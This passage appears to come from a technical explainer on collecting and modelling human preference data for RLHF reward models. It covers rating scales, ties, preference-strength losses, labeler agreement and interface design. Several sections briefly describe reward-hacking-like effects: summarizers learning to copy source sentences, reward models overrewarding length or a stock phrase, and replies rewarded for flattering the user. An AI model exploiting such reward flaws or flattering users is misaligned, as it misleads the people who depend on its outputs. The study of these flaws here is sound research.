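Annotators can then label some of the completions as good, normal or bad, and training moves the probability towards the matching part of the scale. Training can still use pairs without these labels. Adding the labels raised average accuracy on three benchmarks by 0.3 to 1.0 points across four model sizes, but lowered accuracy on a fourth, RewardBench, by 0.2 to 2.4 points. Such benchmarks mainly test whether a model ranks completions correctly, so they are a poor measure of whether it can detect when every completion is bad.

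### Ratings and preferences from the same people

InstructGPT's labelers graded each completion before ranking them all. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, used a similar procedure at NVIDIA to find out whether ratings or comparisons train a better reward model. Annotators saw a prompt and two responses, and rated each response on a five-point scale for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They then said which response was better and by how much, and wrote a short justification.

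Three to five annotators judged each pair. The researchers recorded the preferences as numbers from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). They averaged the three most similar answers and rounded the result. They left out the 10% of pairs for which even these three answers spanned more than two points. For example, if the answers were −3, −1, 2 and 3, the three most similar would be −1, 2 and 3, which span four points.

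The preferences closely followed the difference in helpfulness ratings, with a correlation of 0.90. This probably overstates how well separate ratings would predict a choice, because the annotators rated both responses just before comparing them. The ratings also did not capture every difference, since two responses can both deserve a 3 even though one is slightly better. When both responses had the same helpfulness rating, the combined preference still favored one of them in 45.5% of cases.

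Wang and colleagues trained reward models based on Llama 3.1 70B on each kind of data and tested them on RewardBench, a set of about 3,000 prompts, each with a better and a worse response. A model that learned to predict helpfulness ratings chose the better response 93.0% of the time. The best model trained only on preferences reached 92.7%. Training on the ratings first and then on the preferences gave 93.7%. The researchers concluded that the data format matters little as long as training uses all the information in it, including the strength of each preference.

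Their rating-based model has a practical advantage that RewardBench doesn't measure. It predicts helpfulness on a scale from 0 to 4, so a developer can discard every response that scores below 3. Their best preference-trained model has no such cutoff, and its scores on the benchmark ranged from −33.5 to 2.7.

### Ties

Christiano and colleagues kept pairs with no winner as training data. Their simulated labeler declared a tie when neither clip contained any reward, which happened fairly often in some Atari games. They found ties quite informative as long as there weren't too many.

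Dropping ties can distort a reward model for text. Suppose labelers compare many pairs of answers that differ only in length. They call most pairs equal, but choose the longer answer in most of the rest. If the developer discards the ties, the remaining data greatly overstates how much people prefer longer answers.

HelpSteer2 offered no tie option, because the researchers wanted annotators to look closely at small differences instead of avoiding a choice. Annotators could choose "Neither response is valid", but only when both responses were so bad that naming a winner was pointless. Some pairs still ended up tied because annotators disagreed. For example, answers of −1, −1 and 1 average −0.33, which rounds to 0. About 22% of pairs ended up at 0, and the researchers excluded them from training. With only one annotator per pair, they could not have told these forced choices from real preferences.

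### Scales of preference strength

Stiennon and colleagues asked labelers to rate, on a nine-point scale, how confident they were that one summary was better than the other. Bai and colleagues used eight levels of preference with no tie. For Llama 2, Meta's annotators picked the better response and then chose one of four descriptions of how much better it was. The experiments in *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) used MultiPref, a public dataset with a five-level scale that includes a tie.

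| Data | Levels | What the labeler reports |
|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | 9 | Confidence that one summary is better |
| Bai and colleagues | 8 | Strength of preference for either reply, with no tie |
| Llama 2 | 4 for the chosen response | Significantly better, better, slightly better or negligibly better |
| HelpSteer2 | 6, plus "Neither response is valid" | Much better, better or slightly better, for either response |
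| MultiPref | 5 | A clear or slight preference for either response, or a tie |

Llama 2's four levels apply to whichever response the annotator chose, so there are eight possible answers, the same number as on Bai's scale.

A more important distinction is between how confident a labeler is and how much better they think one response is. A labeler can be certain that a summary is better without a spelling mistake, but think it only slightly better. Another may suspect that one of two medical answers contains a serious error without being sure which. High confidence is a reason to trust the label, and a large difference in quality is a reason to set the two scores far apart.

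Annotators also use the same words differently. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) contains 40,476 preferences collected with HelpSteer2's seven options. In three of its four parts, the most common answers were near "better" for one response or the other. In the fourth, which has non-English prompts, most answers were near the middle, as in HelpSteer2.

| Data | Source of prompts | Labeling company | Most common preferences |
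|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | ShareGPT | Scale AI | Near 0 |
| HelpSteer3, general and science | WildChat | Scale AI | Near −2 and 2 |
| HelpSteer3, code | ShareGPT | Scale AI | Near −2 and 2 |
| HelpSteer3, other languages | ShareGPT | Translated | Near 0 |

The researchers suggest that Scale AI may have trained its annotators to give stronger judgments, or that the prompts in other languages were easier, which made the responses more alike. Neither explanation fits all four rows, because Scale AI also labeled HelpSteer2, where hedged answers were common, and the code prompts came from the same collection of user conversations as the prompts in other languages. Whatever the cause, "slightly better" may mean different things in different datasets, or even in different parts of the same dataset.

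### What to do with weak preferences

Stiennon and colleagues found that low-confidence labels were worth keeping in the training data. Bai and colleagues dropped comparisons with the weakest level of preference and weighted the rest equally.

Dropping weak preferences can be reasonable because they may carry little information. Suppose half of the labels are strong preferences that are right 90% of the time, and the other half are weak preferences that are right 60% of the time. A strong label then carries about 18 times as much information as a weak one, so dropping the weak half loses only about 5% of the total.

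Weak preferences often concern completions that are nearly the same, so dropping them removes examples of the fine distinctions that reinforcement learning requires. Developers can instead keep the weak labels and change the loss so that a strong preference has more effect than a weak one.

### Margins, scaling and soft labels

Let Δ be the chosen completion's score minus the rejected one's. The plain loss, −log σ(Δ), doesn't depend on how strong the labeler says the preference is. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou et al., 2026) describes three common ways to include strength.

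The first is the margin loss, which Meta introduced for Llama 2:

$$L_{\text{margin}} = -\log \sigma(\Delta - m)$$

In one version, the margin m is 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for "negligibly better".

Suppose the reward model scores the chosen completion 2.0 and the rejected one 1.0, and the labeler rated the chosen one significantly better, which sets a margin of 3. The plain loss is −log σ(1) = 0.31, and the margin loss is −log σ(1 − 3) = 2.13. The plain loss treats the pair as nearly learned and pushes the scores apart with a strength of 1 − σ(1) = 0.27. The margin loss pushes with a strength of 0.88, because the scores differ by only 1.

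Wang and colleagues proposed a scaled loss for HelpSteer2, which moves m outside the logarithm:

$$L_{\text{scaled}} = -m \log \sigma(\Delta)$$

Weighting HelpSteer2's three preference strengths 3, 2 and 1 makes a "much better" pair count as much as three copies of a "slightly better" pair.

Soft labels treat strength as a probability p that the chosen completion really is better:

$$L_{\text{soft}} = -p \log \sigma(\Delta) - (1 - p) \log \sigma(-\Delta)$$

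Afsharrad and colleagues give 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65 as example values for four levels. The table shows how strongly each loss pushes the scores apart when Δ = 1. A negative number means the loss pushes them closer together.

| Stated strength | Plain | Margin | Scaled | Soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly or much better | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.22 |
| Better | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.12 |
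| Slightly better | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.02 |
| Negligibly better | 0.27 | 0.27 | not on the scale | −0.08 |

The margin and scaled losses look similar here but differ once the scores are further apart. At Δ = 4, the gradient for a pair labelled "much better" has magnitude 0.27 under the margin loss and 0.05 under the scaled loss. The margin loss stretches the reward scale, so a gap of 1 no longer corresponds to a 73% chance of winning. Larger gaps also weaken the KL penalty relative to the reward unless the developer raises β. The scaled loss changes each pair's weight but sets no target for the gap.

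Soft labels set a target for the gap Δ, because the loss is lowest when σ(Δ) equals p. For the four example values of p, the target gaps are 2.9, 1.7, 1.1 and 0.6. Training on a weak preference can therefore reduce a gap that has become too large, which the margin and scaled losses never do.

On HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues got these RewardBench results:

| Loss | Trained on preferences only | Trained on ratings first |
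|---|---|---|
| Plain | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Margin | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Scaled | 92.7 | 93.7 |

Scaling did best in both columns, and NVIDIA used it again for HelpSteer3. But the advantage is about one point on one benchmark. HelpSteer3 no longer uses RewardBench, partly because the top models already scored above 95% and partly because some of the better responses could be identified from superficial clues such as answer formatting.

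The benefit was even less clear when Wang and colleagues built strength of preference into DPO. On Arena Hard, which a language model judges, the plain, margin and scaled versions scored 52.8, 52.6 and 52.9, with a margin of error of roughly 3 points. According to Lambert, Meta removed the margin for Llama 3 because its benefit shrank as the amount of data grew.

### Learning the thresholds

Someone has to choose the margins, weights and probabilities in these losses, and the best values may change with the wording of the scale or the people using it. Afsharrad and colleagues instead use ordinal regression, a statistical method for ordered answers with no fixed distance between them. Their model learns thresholds that divide the possible score differences into intervals, one for each answer.

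For a scale with three strengths in each direction and a tie, the symmetric version has thresholds at ±ζ₁, ±ζ₂ and ±ζ₃. Here let Δ be the first completion's score minus the second's. The probability of a tie, and of the answer that the first completion is better at level k, are

$$P(\text{tie}) = \sigma(\zeta_1 - \Delta) - \sigma(-\zeta_1 - \Delta), \qquad P(k) = \sigma(\zeta_{k+1} - \Delta) - \sigma(\zeta_k - \Delta)$$

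with ζ₄ set to infinity. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the labeler's answer.

Suppose the thresholds are 0.5, 1.5 and 3, and Δ = 1. The model then gives these probabilities:

| Labeler's answer | First is better | Second is better |
|---|---|---|
| Much better | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Better | 0.26 | 0.06 |
| Slightly better | 0.24 | 0.11 |

The remaining 0.20 is the probability of a tie, so ties become ordinary training data. If the labeler calls the first completion better, the loss is −log 0.26, or 1.35. If Δ were 5 and the labeler called the first completion only slightly better, the loss would be 4.0, and training would reduce Δ.

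Learning scores and thresholds together can make both grow indefinitely. If every training pair already falls in the correct interval, multiplying all the scores and thresholds by the same number above 1 lowers the loss. The researchers prevent this by adding a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared thresholds.

They trained three language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters as reward models, separately on HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. They tested each resulting model on RewardBench and on RM-Bench, a harder benchmark that includes pairs in which the worse response is longer or has more formatting. That makes 12 tests for each loss. The table gives averages calculated from their results.

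| Loss | RM-Bench | RewardBench | Tests in which it did best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | 62.8 | 75.4 | 1 |
| Scaled | 62.0 | 76.8 | 2 |
| Soft labels | 59.9 | 73.8 | 1 |
| Ordinal, symmetric thresholds | 63.8 | 78.5 | 7 |
| Ordinal, independent thresholds | 60.1 | 75.1 | 0 |
| All-threshold | 60.7 | 75.3 | 1 |

The all-threshold loss adds a penalty for every threshold that the score difference is on the wrong side of, without modeling the probability of each answer. Symmetric thresholds gave the best average on both benchmarks, but beat the best older method by only 1 to 2 points. In individual tests, the order of the methods varied between language models. The version with independent thresholds did worse than the simple margin and scaled losses, so learning thresholds is not enough by itself. The main comparison leaves out the plain loss, so it doesn't show how much any of these methods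 gains from using preference strength.

A separate analysis includes the plain loss, for one language model trained on HelpSteer2. Training with the symmetric version led to 282 errors on RewardBench, compared with 433 for the plain loss. In these errors, the worse response scored higher by an average of 0.5 with the symmetric version and 3.8 with the plain loss. The smaller margin is probably due in part to the penalty on the thresholds, which keeps all the scores on a smaller scale. A fair comparison would divide each model's average error margin by its typical score difference.

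The symmetric model also predicted how strong a preference was. The paper's text reports that about 85% of the model's predictions on held-out data were within one level of the correct answer, but the paper's results for the 448-pair test set show 72.5%. Models trained with the older losses, with thresholds fitted afterwards, reached at most 48.7%. These models are a weak baseline, because about 55% of all HelpSteer2 pairs have a combined preference of −1, 0 or 1, and always guessing a tie would therefore beat them if the test set is similar.

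The thresholds may be most useful when labelers differ in how they use a scale. When Afsharrad and colleagues shifted labels by one level, accuracy on RewardBench hardly changed, even when they shifted every label. A stricter or more cautious labeling team could shift labels in a similar way. Replacing half of the labels with random ones lowered accuracy more, though the model still learned something.

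### Agreement and response time

Developers can also estimate the strength of a preference without asking for it. If four people all choose the same completion, the difference is probably clearer than if they split three to one. People also tend to decide faster when they have a strong preference, so response time could be another signal.

Both signals are imprecise. One labeler may be slower than another on every comparison, and long answers take more time to read. Kaufmann and colleagues' method, ResponseRank, therefore uses only the order of the signals within a group of similar comparisons, such as those by the same person. It ranks the comparisons in each group from strongest to weakest preference and uses the Plackett-Luce model to train the reward model to reproduce that order. Each comparison's score is the reward of the chosen completion minus that of the rejected one, and an extra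 item with a fixed score of 0 always comes last.

Suppose four labelers agreed on comparison A and split three to one on comparison B. If the reward model's differences are 1.7 for A and 0.5 for B, the probability of the correct ranking is

$$\frac{e^{1.7}}{e^{1.7} + e^{0.5} + 1} \times \frac{e^{0.5}}{e^{0.5} + 1} = 0.67 \times 0.62 = 0.42$$

If the two differences were swapped, the probability would be 0.17. The reward model therefore learns to score the completions in A further apart. The item with a score of 0 trains the model to keep both differences positive, so that the chosen completion scores higher. With only one comparison in a group, the formula becomes the ordinary Bradley-Terry probability.

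In simulations with artificial response times, ResponseRank matched the plain loss's performance with 61% to 83% as much data. The researchers then tested it on MultiPref, which has four judgments for each comparison from a pool of 227 workers. They ran each experiment with 30 random seeds and used RewardBench 2 to test performance on unfamiliar data.

| Signal of strength | Result on RewardBench 2, compared with the plain loss |
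|---|---|
| Agreement between annotators | 3.0 points higher |
| Stated strength, clear or slight | 0.6 points higher, not statistically significant |
| Response time | No useful improvement |

When agreement was the signal, the method matched the plain loss with about 30% fewer preference pairs. Stated strength may have helped less because people are unreliable judges of their own preferences. The method also needs comparisons with different strengths in the same group, and these are rare when the only options are "clear" and "slight" and one is chosen much more often.

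Response time may have failed only because of how MultiPref was collected. Its annotators also rated strength, compared the responses in several categories and wrote justifications, so the recorded time covers much more than the choice. Response time might work better for short clips like those in the Atari experiments, where labelers answered within seconds and did nothing else. With long text, annotators spend most of the time reading, even when the choice is obvious.

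Agreement is the best-supported of these signals, but it takes the most labor because several people have to judge every pair. With the same labor, a developer could collect single judgments on four times as many pairs, and the MultiPref experiment doesn't show which approach would train the better reward model.

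## What labelers attend to and how far they agree

In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues trained summarizers using human labels. A majority of three labelers preferred the summary from the model trained on 60,000 labels to the human-written one for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. But the researchers were disappointed that this model copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit and 98% of the time on news.

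The model varied what it copied. It started 77.6% of its news summaries with the article's first three words, but only 1.4% when the article opened with a label such as "Fully charged:". On Reddit the figure fell from 28.3% to 0.2% when the post opened with a word such as "hi" or "so". The researchers couldn't attribute this behavior to the reward model, because GPT-2 skipped such openings before training on any comparisons.

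### Why labelers preferred copies

One explanation is that copying is a safe way to be accurate. The instructions described a summary as bad if it included information that wasn't in the text, and had no rule against copying. The researchers checked 30 summaries per model and dataset themselves.

| Model | Accurate on Reddit | Accurate on news |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 without further training | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
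| Trained on human-written summaries | 8 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Trained on human-written summaries, then on comparisons | 11 of 30 | 20 of 30 |
| Trained on comparisons only | 26 of 30 | 29 of 30 |

A sentence copied from an article usually stays true. The models that paraphrased often swapped names or joined sentences in ways that made them false. GPT-2 occasionally copied sentences even before it was trained on labelers' choices. Those copies were accurate, so labelers had a good reason to pick them, and training made copying more common.

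The other explanation is that labelers checked for copying to save time, since finding a sentence in the article is much faster than judging whether a paraphrase is faithful and covers the main points. Ziegler and colleagues thought accuracy alone couldn't explain why labelers preferred copies even to human-written summaries. They concluded that the labelers had judged something other than the quality the researchers intended, and that online collection had made this harder to catch.

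Later results suggest the labelers were only partly to blame. Stiennon and colleagues trained their own labelers much more closely, yet these labelers also rated the first three sentences of a news article above the human-written summary, by 6.23 to 5.54 on a seven-point scale. The copied sentences were about 50% longer, and adjusting for length lowered their rating to 5.68, so length accounts for about four fifths of the gap.

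The researchers then looked at the 20 comparisons, out of 143, in which a labeler had rated the copied sentences at least three points higher. In 13 of them the human-written summary left out a key point, and in 10 it added information that wasn't in the article, so the labelers' choices were reasonable. News sites had written these summaries as highlights for readers who could see the headline, which the dataset doesn't include.

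The 2019 labelers' strong preference for a post's first three sentences is harder to defend on Reddit, because Stiennon's labelers rated such copies poorly. The two sets of summaries differed because Stiennon's team had removed the very short ones, but the shortcut explanation still fits Reddit much better than news.

### Agreement rates and chance

Labelers who follow a shared standard should often make the same choice. The table gives agreement rates from four projects. The last column adjusts each rate for chance using (agreement − chance) / (1 − chance), so 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

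| Task and people | Agreement | Chance | Share of the distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy continuations, best of four (2019): two labelers | 38% | 25% | 0.17 |
| An author and a labeler | 44% | 25% | 0.25 |
| Two authors | 62% | 25% | 0.49 |
| Reddit summaries, best of four (2019): two labelers | 46% | 25% | 0.28 |
| An author and a labeler | 38% | 25% | 0.17 |
| Two authors | 61% | 25% | 0.48 |
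| Reddit summaries, pairs (2020): two labelers | 72% | 50% | 0.44 |
| A labeler and a researcher | 77% | 50% | 0.54 |
| Two researchers | 73% | 50% | 0.46 |
| InstructGPT's customer requests (2022): two labelers | 72.6% | 50%, if counted in pairs | 0.45 |
| Anthropic's chat replies, pairs (2022): a worker and a researcher | 63% | 50% | 0.26 |

The main text of the 2019 paper gives 38% and 46% as agreement between authors and labelers. Its appendix, which lists every combination, gives the same figures as agreement between two labelers, and the table follows the appendix.

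Without the correction, the 2019 authors seem to agree with each other less often than the 2020 researchers, at about 61% against 73%. With it, the rates are about equal, so choosing among four options can't by itself explain the poor agreement in 2019. The labelers agreed with each other and with the authors much less than the authors agreed among themselves. On Reddit summaries, labelers agreed with each other more often than with the authors, which would be expected if many of them used the same shortcut. But the 8-point gap is only weak evidence of this, because the margins of error are 2 and 5 points, and on happy continuations labelers agreed more often with the authors than with each other.

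The correction doesn't make the projects fully comparable. Stiennon and colleagues left out comparisons in which either person was indifferent, which raises agreement. They also kept only labelers who agreed with them often enough during training. These trained labelers probably agreed with researchers about as often as researchers agreed with each other, since the slightly higher rate measured for labelers is within the margin of error.

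Difficulty also affects agreement, but the range of about 65% to 85% reflects skill too, because the low end comes from the least skilled labelers judging the hardest pairs and the high end from the most skilled judging the easiest. The researchers' own range, about 65% to 80%, is a better guide to the effect of difficulty alone. Summaries also become harder to tell apart as models improve. Two labelers agreed on 71% of pairs from the larger supervised model and on 60% (±6 points) of pairs from the policy trained with human feedback.

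### What three labels per comparison gained

For part of the training data, Stiennon and colleagues had enough labels to take the majority choice of three labelers, which raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%.

A simple model predicts almost the same gain. Suppose each person independently picks the better summary with probability p. Two people then agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², so 72% agreement means p is about 0.83. The majority vote of three such people would be right 92% of the time and would agree 78% of the time with a researcher who is right 83% of the time.

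This match doesn't show that the minority was wrong. If 83% of people prefer one style of summary and 17% prefer another, the majority of three labelers will usually prefer the more popular style, and the figures will look the same as if the minority had made mistakes.

The researchers usually collected only one label per comparison, to cover as many comparisons as possible. In the simple model, three labels on different pairs give about 1.04 bits in total, while the majority vote of three labels on one pair gives about 0.61. Voting is more useful for final evaluations, where a wrong label directly distorts the result.

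### Teaching labelers a standard

To avoid the problems of 2019, Stiennon and colleagues compared many summaries themselves and discussed disagreements with a few early labelers before writing instructions for a larger group. New labelers went through paid training on a shared set of comparisons. For some of these, they immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept the labelers who were fast enough and agreed with them often enough. They paid by the hour rather than per comparison, which weakens the incentive to take shortcuts.

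The 2019 instructions for summaries were a handful of short points. The new ones listed six qualities, roughly in order of importance:

- essence, or how well the summary represents the post
- clarity
- accuracy
- purpose, such as asking for advice if the post does
- conciseness
- style

According to the instructions, no fixed rule could settle conflicts between these qualities, and labelers would learn to weigh them through practice and feedback. Labelers could ask questions and discuss hard cases in a shared chat room. The researchers also held office hours and sometimes made video calls to talk through disagreements. Between 10% and 20% of each labeler's comparisons came from a shared pool, which let the researchers measure agreement and show labelers where they differed.

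Before comparing summaries, labelers read each one without the post and wrote down what they took it to mean. A summary such as "She told her sister that she was moving out" leaves open which of the two is leaving. Someone who reads the summary first is more likely to notice the ambiguity than someone who already knows the answer from the post. The researchers found this step helpful, but they didn't measure its effect separately.

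The resulting policy no longer drifted towards copying. Measured by matching pairs of adjacent words, its larger version copied 46% of its Reddit summaries, compared with 49% for the supervised model it started from. The labelers' training was not the only reason, because the 2019 version that also started from a supervised summarizer had already copied whole sentences only 6% of the time on Reddit and 30% on news.

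Labeling the training set this carefully took thousands of hours, along with much of the researchers' own time. Removing labels afterwards was no substitute, since leaving out the workers who agreed least with the researchers didn't make the reward model more accurate. Even those workers' labels apparently contained useful information.

### How much of the improvement was length

The policies trained on human feedback wrote longer summaries than the people or the supervised models did. To separate length from other qualities, Stiennon and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to the labelers' choices:

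$$\log \frac{P(1 \text{ wins})}{P(2 \text{ wins})} = a_1 - a_2 + c \log \frac{L_1}{L_2}$$

Each source of summaries has its own strength a, and L₁ and L₂ are the lengths of the two summaries. Setting the lengths equal removes the last term, which gives the predicted preference without the effect of length. Suppose one policy wins 70% of comparisons, its summaries are a third longer, and c is 0.8. The log-odds then fall from 0.85 to 0.62, and the win rate falls to 65%.

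Controlling for length lowered the policies' win rates against the human-written summaries by about 5 percentage points, but the 6.7-billion-parameter policy still won about 65% of the time. Length explained about a third of that policy's advantage over the supervised model of the same size.

The adjustment may remove some real quality. Labelers who rated the summaries separately gave the policy higher marks on every dimension, especially for covering the important information, which usually takes more words. Whether a longer summary is better depends on how much the reader wants to know, and the researchers call that choice arbitrary within the limit of 24 to 48 tokens.

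The reward model exaggerated the preference for length. Labelers edited summaries to improve them, and other labelers then compared the versions without knowing which was edited.

| Improving edit | Labelers preferred it | The larger reward model preferred it |
|---|---|---|
| Made the summary longer | 88.6% | 89.2% |
| Made the summary shorter | 76.2% | 66.0% |

When an edit added text, the reward model preferred the improved version as often as the labelers did. When an edit removed text, it preferred the improved version 10 points less often than they did, and the paper's main text reports a slightly larger gap. Training a policy on this reward therefore favors long outputs more than the labelers' own choices would.

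### Openings, layout, flattery and order

*DxHF* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) points out that people who compare long texts may not read them carefully, and may forget parts or fail to compare every detail. A labeler who decides after the first paragraph gives the opening too much weight. Labelers can also give too much weight to a confident tone. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists the preference for fluent but wrong answers among the common errors in preference data and recommends fact-checking or expert labelers.

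A reward model can also learn to reward a phrase that often appears in good answers, even where it doesn't belong. Most posts in Stiennon's data ask for advice, so a good summary often ends with a question. Posts on the forum r/tifu instead tell embarrassing stories. When the researchers added "What should I do?" to the human-written summaries of these stories, the smaller reward model scored the altered version higher 66% of the time. The larger one did so only about a quarter of the time.

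Layout is partly a matter of taste. A bulleted list helps a labeler find the main points, but it can also make thin content look organized. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) sorted the reasons for disagreement in preference datasets into ten categories and found that most disagreements came from factors such as response style or an unclear task. Disagreement between annotators who reliably like lists and those who reliably dislike them isn't random error, so collecting more labels won't resolve it.

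The risk of rewarding replies for agreeing with the user is greater when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the replies. Suppose a user writes that their business plan is excellent and asks for comments. One reply praises the plan, and the other notes that it omits rent. The user may enjoy the praise and choose that reply, while a labeler judging someone else's conversation has less reason to. That labeler may still choose the praise if the instructions describe a good reply as friendly and supportive.

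Screen layout, including the position of each completion, also affects labelers' answers. Suppose labelers pick whichever completion is on the left in 20% of comparisons, and prefer model A's completion in 80% of the rest. A wins 84% of comparisons if its completion is always on the left, 64% if it's always on the right, and 74% if positions are random. Randomizing the order, as Ziegler and colleagues did in their evaluations, stops position from favoring either model, but careless answers still make the difference between the models look smaller.

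The same labeler may also judge differently from one hour to the next. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes that a label depends partly on the labeler's state at the time, so differences between a person's labels may not just be random variation around one fixed preference. Datasets often include timestamps, which could be used to check whether people's choices shift during a long session. So far, the paper's proposal is a hypothesis with a plan for testing it.

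### Changing the question

Instructions and interfaces can change people's answers even when their goals stay the same. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested this with paths through a simple grid game rather than text. In the game, a delivery vehicle loses 1 point for each move, gains 1 for each coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination. The researchers taught all participants these rewards, then asked them to compare short paths.

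Suppose the vehicle starts six moves from its destination. On path A it moves three steps away and collects two coins, for a total of −1. On path B it moves three steps closer and collects nothing, for a total of −3. The Bradley-Terry formula from the Atari experiments uses these totals, so it predicts that a person will choose A with probability 0.88.

But path B is better, because a vehicle that then continues directly to its destination finishes with 44 points after B and 40 after A. Path A therefore has a regret of 4, meaning its decisions lose 4 points compared with the best possible play, while B has a regret of 0. If people compare regret, the same formula predicts that they will choose A with probability 0.02. A reward model trained on the assumption that people compare sums will interpret these choices incorrectly.

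The researchers tried to move people's answers towards one rule or the other, and compared them with a control group.

| Change | People per group | Towards summed reward | Towards low regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show each path's sum or regret on the screen | 39 to 43 | Yes | Yes |
| Teach people to calculate it | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Teach it in one game, then collect answers in another | 10 | Yes | No |
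| Reword the question | 9 | Yes, slightly | Slightly, not statistically significant |

Showing people the numbers requires knowing the true reward, so it only tests whether they can be influenced at all. Rewording the question is the easiest change to use in practice. The control group saw "Which path do you prefer?" The researchers asked "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" to encourage people to add up rewards, and "Which path reflects better decision-making?" to encourage them to compare regret. The 2017 Atari instruction to choose the clip "in which better things happen" is close to the question about outcomes, so it suited the formula that Christiano and colleagues used.

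When nobody tried to influence them, people's choices tended to fit regret better than summed reward, which left less room to move those choices towards regret. Calculating regret was also tiring. People who learned to calculate it in one game and then had to learn another reported more trouble concentrating.

In a version of the game with random outcomes, the researchers changed the question to "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to get people to consider where the vehicle ended up as well as the points collected. Preferences instead shifted significantly towards regret.

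Rewards learned from the influenced answers usually led to good play more often, but teaching people to add up rewards produced a worse learned reward even though it made their answers fit the formula better. The groups were small, and the significance tests compared individual answers. Because each person gave dozens of answers, the results may look more certain than they are.

The difference between these rules largely disappears for a single reply to a prompt, as Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues acknowledge. It reappears when labelers compare longer conversations or the work of an agent. An agent may make a sensible search that finds nothing, or guess a file name and happen to be right. A labeler asked which run is better needs to know whether to judge the outcome or the decisions.

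### Splitting answers into claims

DxHF breaks two responses into claims and links the similar ones, labeling each link with a shared keyword. It fades claims that seem less relevant to the request. Pointing at a claim highlights its counterparts in the other response. The labeler can sort the claims by relevance or return to the full text.

Suppose two long answers explain how to store cooked rice. A sentence in the second paragraph of one recommends refrigerating the rice within an hour, and a sentence near the end of the other allows six hours. DxHF could show these sentences as linked claims, so the labeler wouldn't have to find and remember both.

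Shi and colleagues tested the interface online with 160 people, using responses from Anthropic's released helpfulness data. Accuracy was 4.7% higher than with ordinary side-by-side text, and 6.4% higher when people were unsure. Each comparison took about 18 seconds longer. A further test with 36 people suggested that sorting the claims helped people focus on key information and that the links made comparing easier.

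Accuracy here means agreement with the choices recorded in the dataset. Given how often Anthropic's researchers disagreed with its workers, some of those choices were probably poor. A person who noticed a factual error that the original worker had missed would count as wrong. The result shows that DxHF helped people reproduce earlier judgments of helpfulness. A test with expert-checked answers would better measure whether it helps them find errors.

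Shi and colleagues recommend the interface for comparing facts and completing tasks, but consider it poorly suited to judging tone, style or coherence. A joke, for example, stops being funny when it is split into separate claims. The labeler also depends on the software that extracts and fades the claims. If the software drops the word "not" or fades a dangerous detail, the labeler may miss an error that was plain in the original text.

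### Error and real disagreement

Better interfaces and instructions can reduce errors, but some disagreement remains because people want different things. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) shows one pair of summaries from the training data of Stiennon and colleagues that split 22 people evenly and another on which everyone agreed.

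Another pair summarizes a post by a woman whose mother left when she was 14 and who is afraid that shopping for a wedding dress will make her cry in front of her future mother-in-law. One summary says that she has doubts about trying on dresses and about her bridal party. This covers more of the post, but she never says that she doubts whether to try on dresses. The other says only that she expects to cry and offend her mother-in-law, which is accurate but leaves out most of the situation. Four labelers chose the broader summary and three chose the accurate one. The two groups may have weighed coverage and accuracy differently, without anyone misreading anything.

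Asking the same labeler again helps to show whether an answer reflects a real preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) recommends repeating some items in a later session, rewording others and varying their order. A labeler whose answer keeps changing may have no real preference, or may form one on the spot from whatever stands out. In surveys, many people answer questions they have no opinion on, and the answers shift sharply when "I don't know" is an option.

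Labelers whose own answers stay the same over time may still disagree with one another because they interpret the question differently. One may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third practical. The developer should first clarify the question. If labelers still disagree once they understand it in the same way, the difference is probably one of values or taste.

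Ghafouri and colleagues also examined ratings in two datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's judgment of whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by about 13 points on a 100-point scale. Close votes can flip whenever annotators are removed, so the 18.6% means little without knowing how many judgments would flip if the same number of annotators were removed at random. But the researchers found that the inconsistency was skewed in one direction, so averaging over more people wouldn't remove it.

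When Stiennon and colleagues discussed comparisons, their agreement with one another rose to about 95%, though it's hard to say why. Some of them had presumably overlooked something, and others may have given way to a colleague. Training labelers to match the researchers likewise raises agreement partly by replacing the labelers' standards with the researchers'. That is reasonable for summaries, but where people disagree about what a model should do, Stiennon and colleagues advise against treating researchers' labels as the correct answers and recommend hiring labelers from the groups that the model will affect.

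A standard reward model can't represent a division among labelers, because it gives each completion one score. If half of the labelers strongly prefer a blunt answer and half strongly prefer a gentle one, the best fit gives both answers the same score, as it would if every labeler were indifferent.

An uneven split among labelers affects the policy more than an even one, and can make it almost never give the answer the minority prefers. If 70% of labelers prefer the short answer for a prompt and 30% prefer the long one, the reward model learns a score difference of ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. If β is 0.05, the value Stiennon and colleagues used, and the reference model is equally likely to write either answer, the optimal policy writes the short answer about 23 million times as often as the long one.

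## Comparisons by product users, language models and automatic checks

A developer whose chatbot already has many users can ask them for preferences instead of paying labelers. Language models and simple programs can also compare answers without a person reading them.

### Two answers on a user's screen

ChatGPT sometimes shows a user two answers to the same message and asks which is better. *Preference Data*, a chapter of Lambert's book, shows an example in which the answers came from two test versions of the model and had nearly the same content. The usual loss works on this data without changes because, like a labeler's comparison, it consists of the conversation so far, two answers and a choice.

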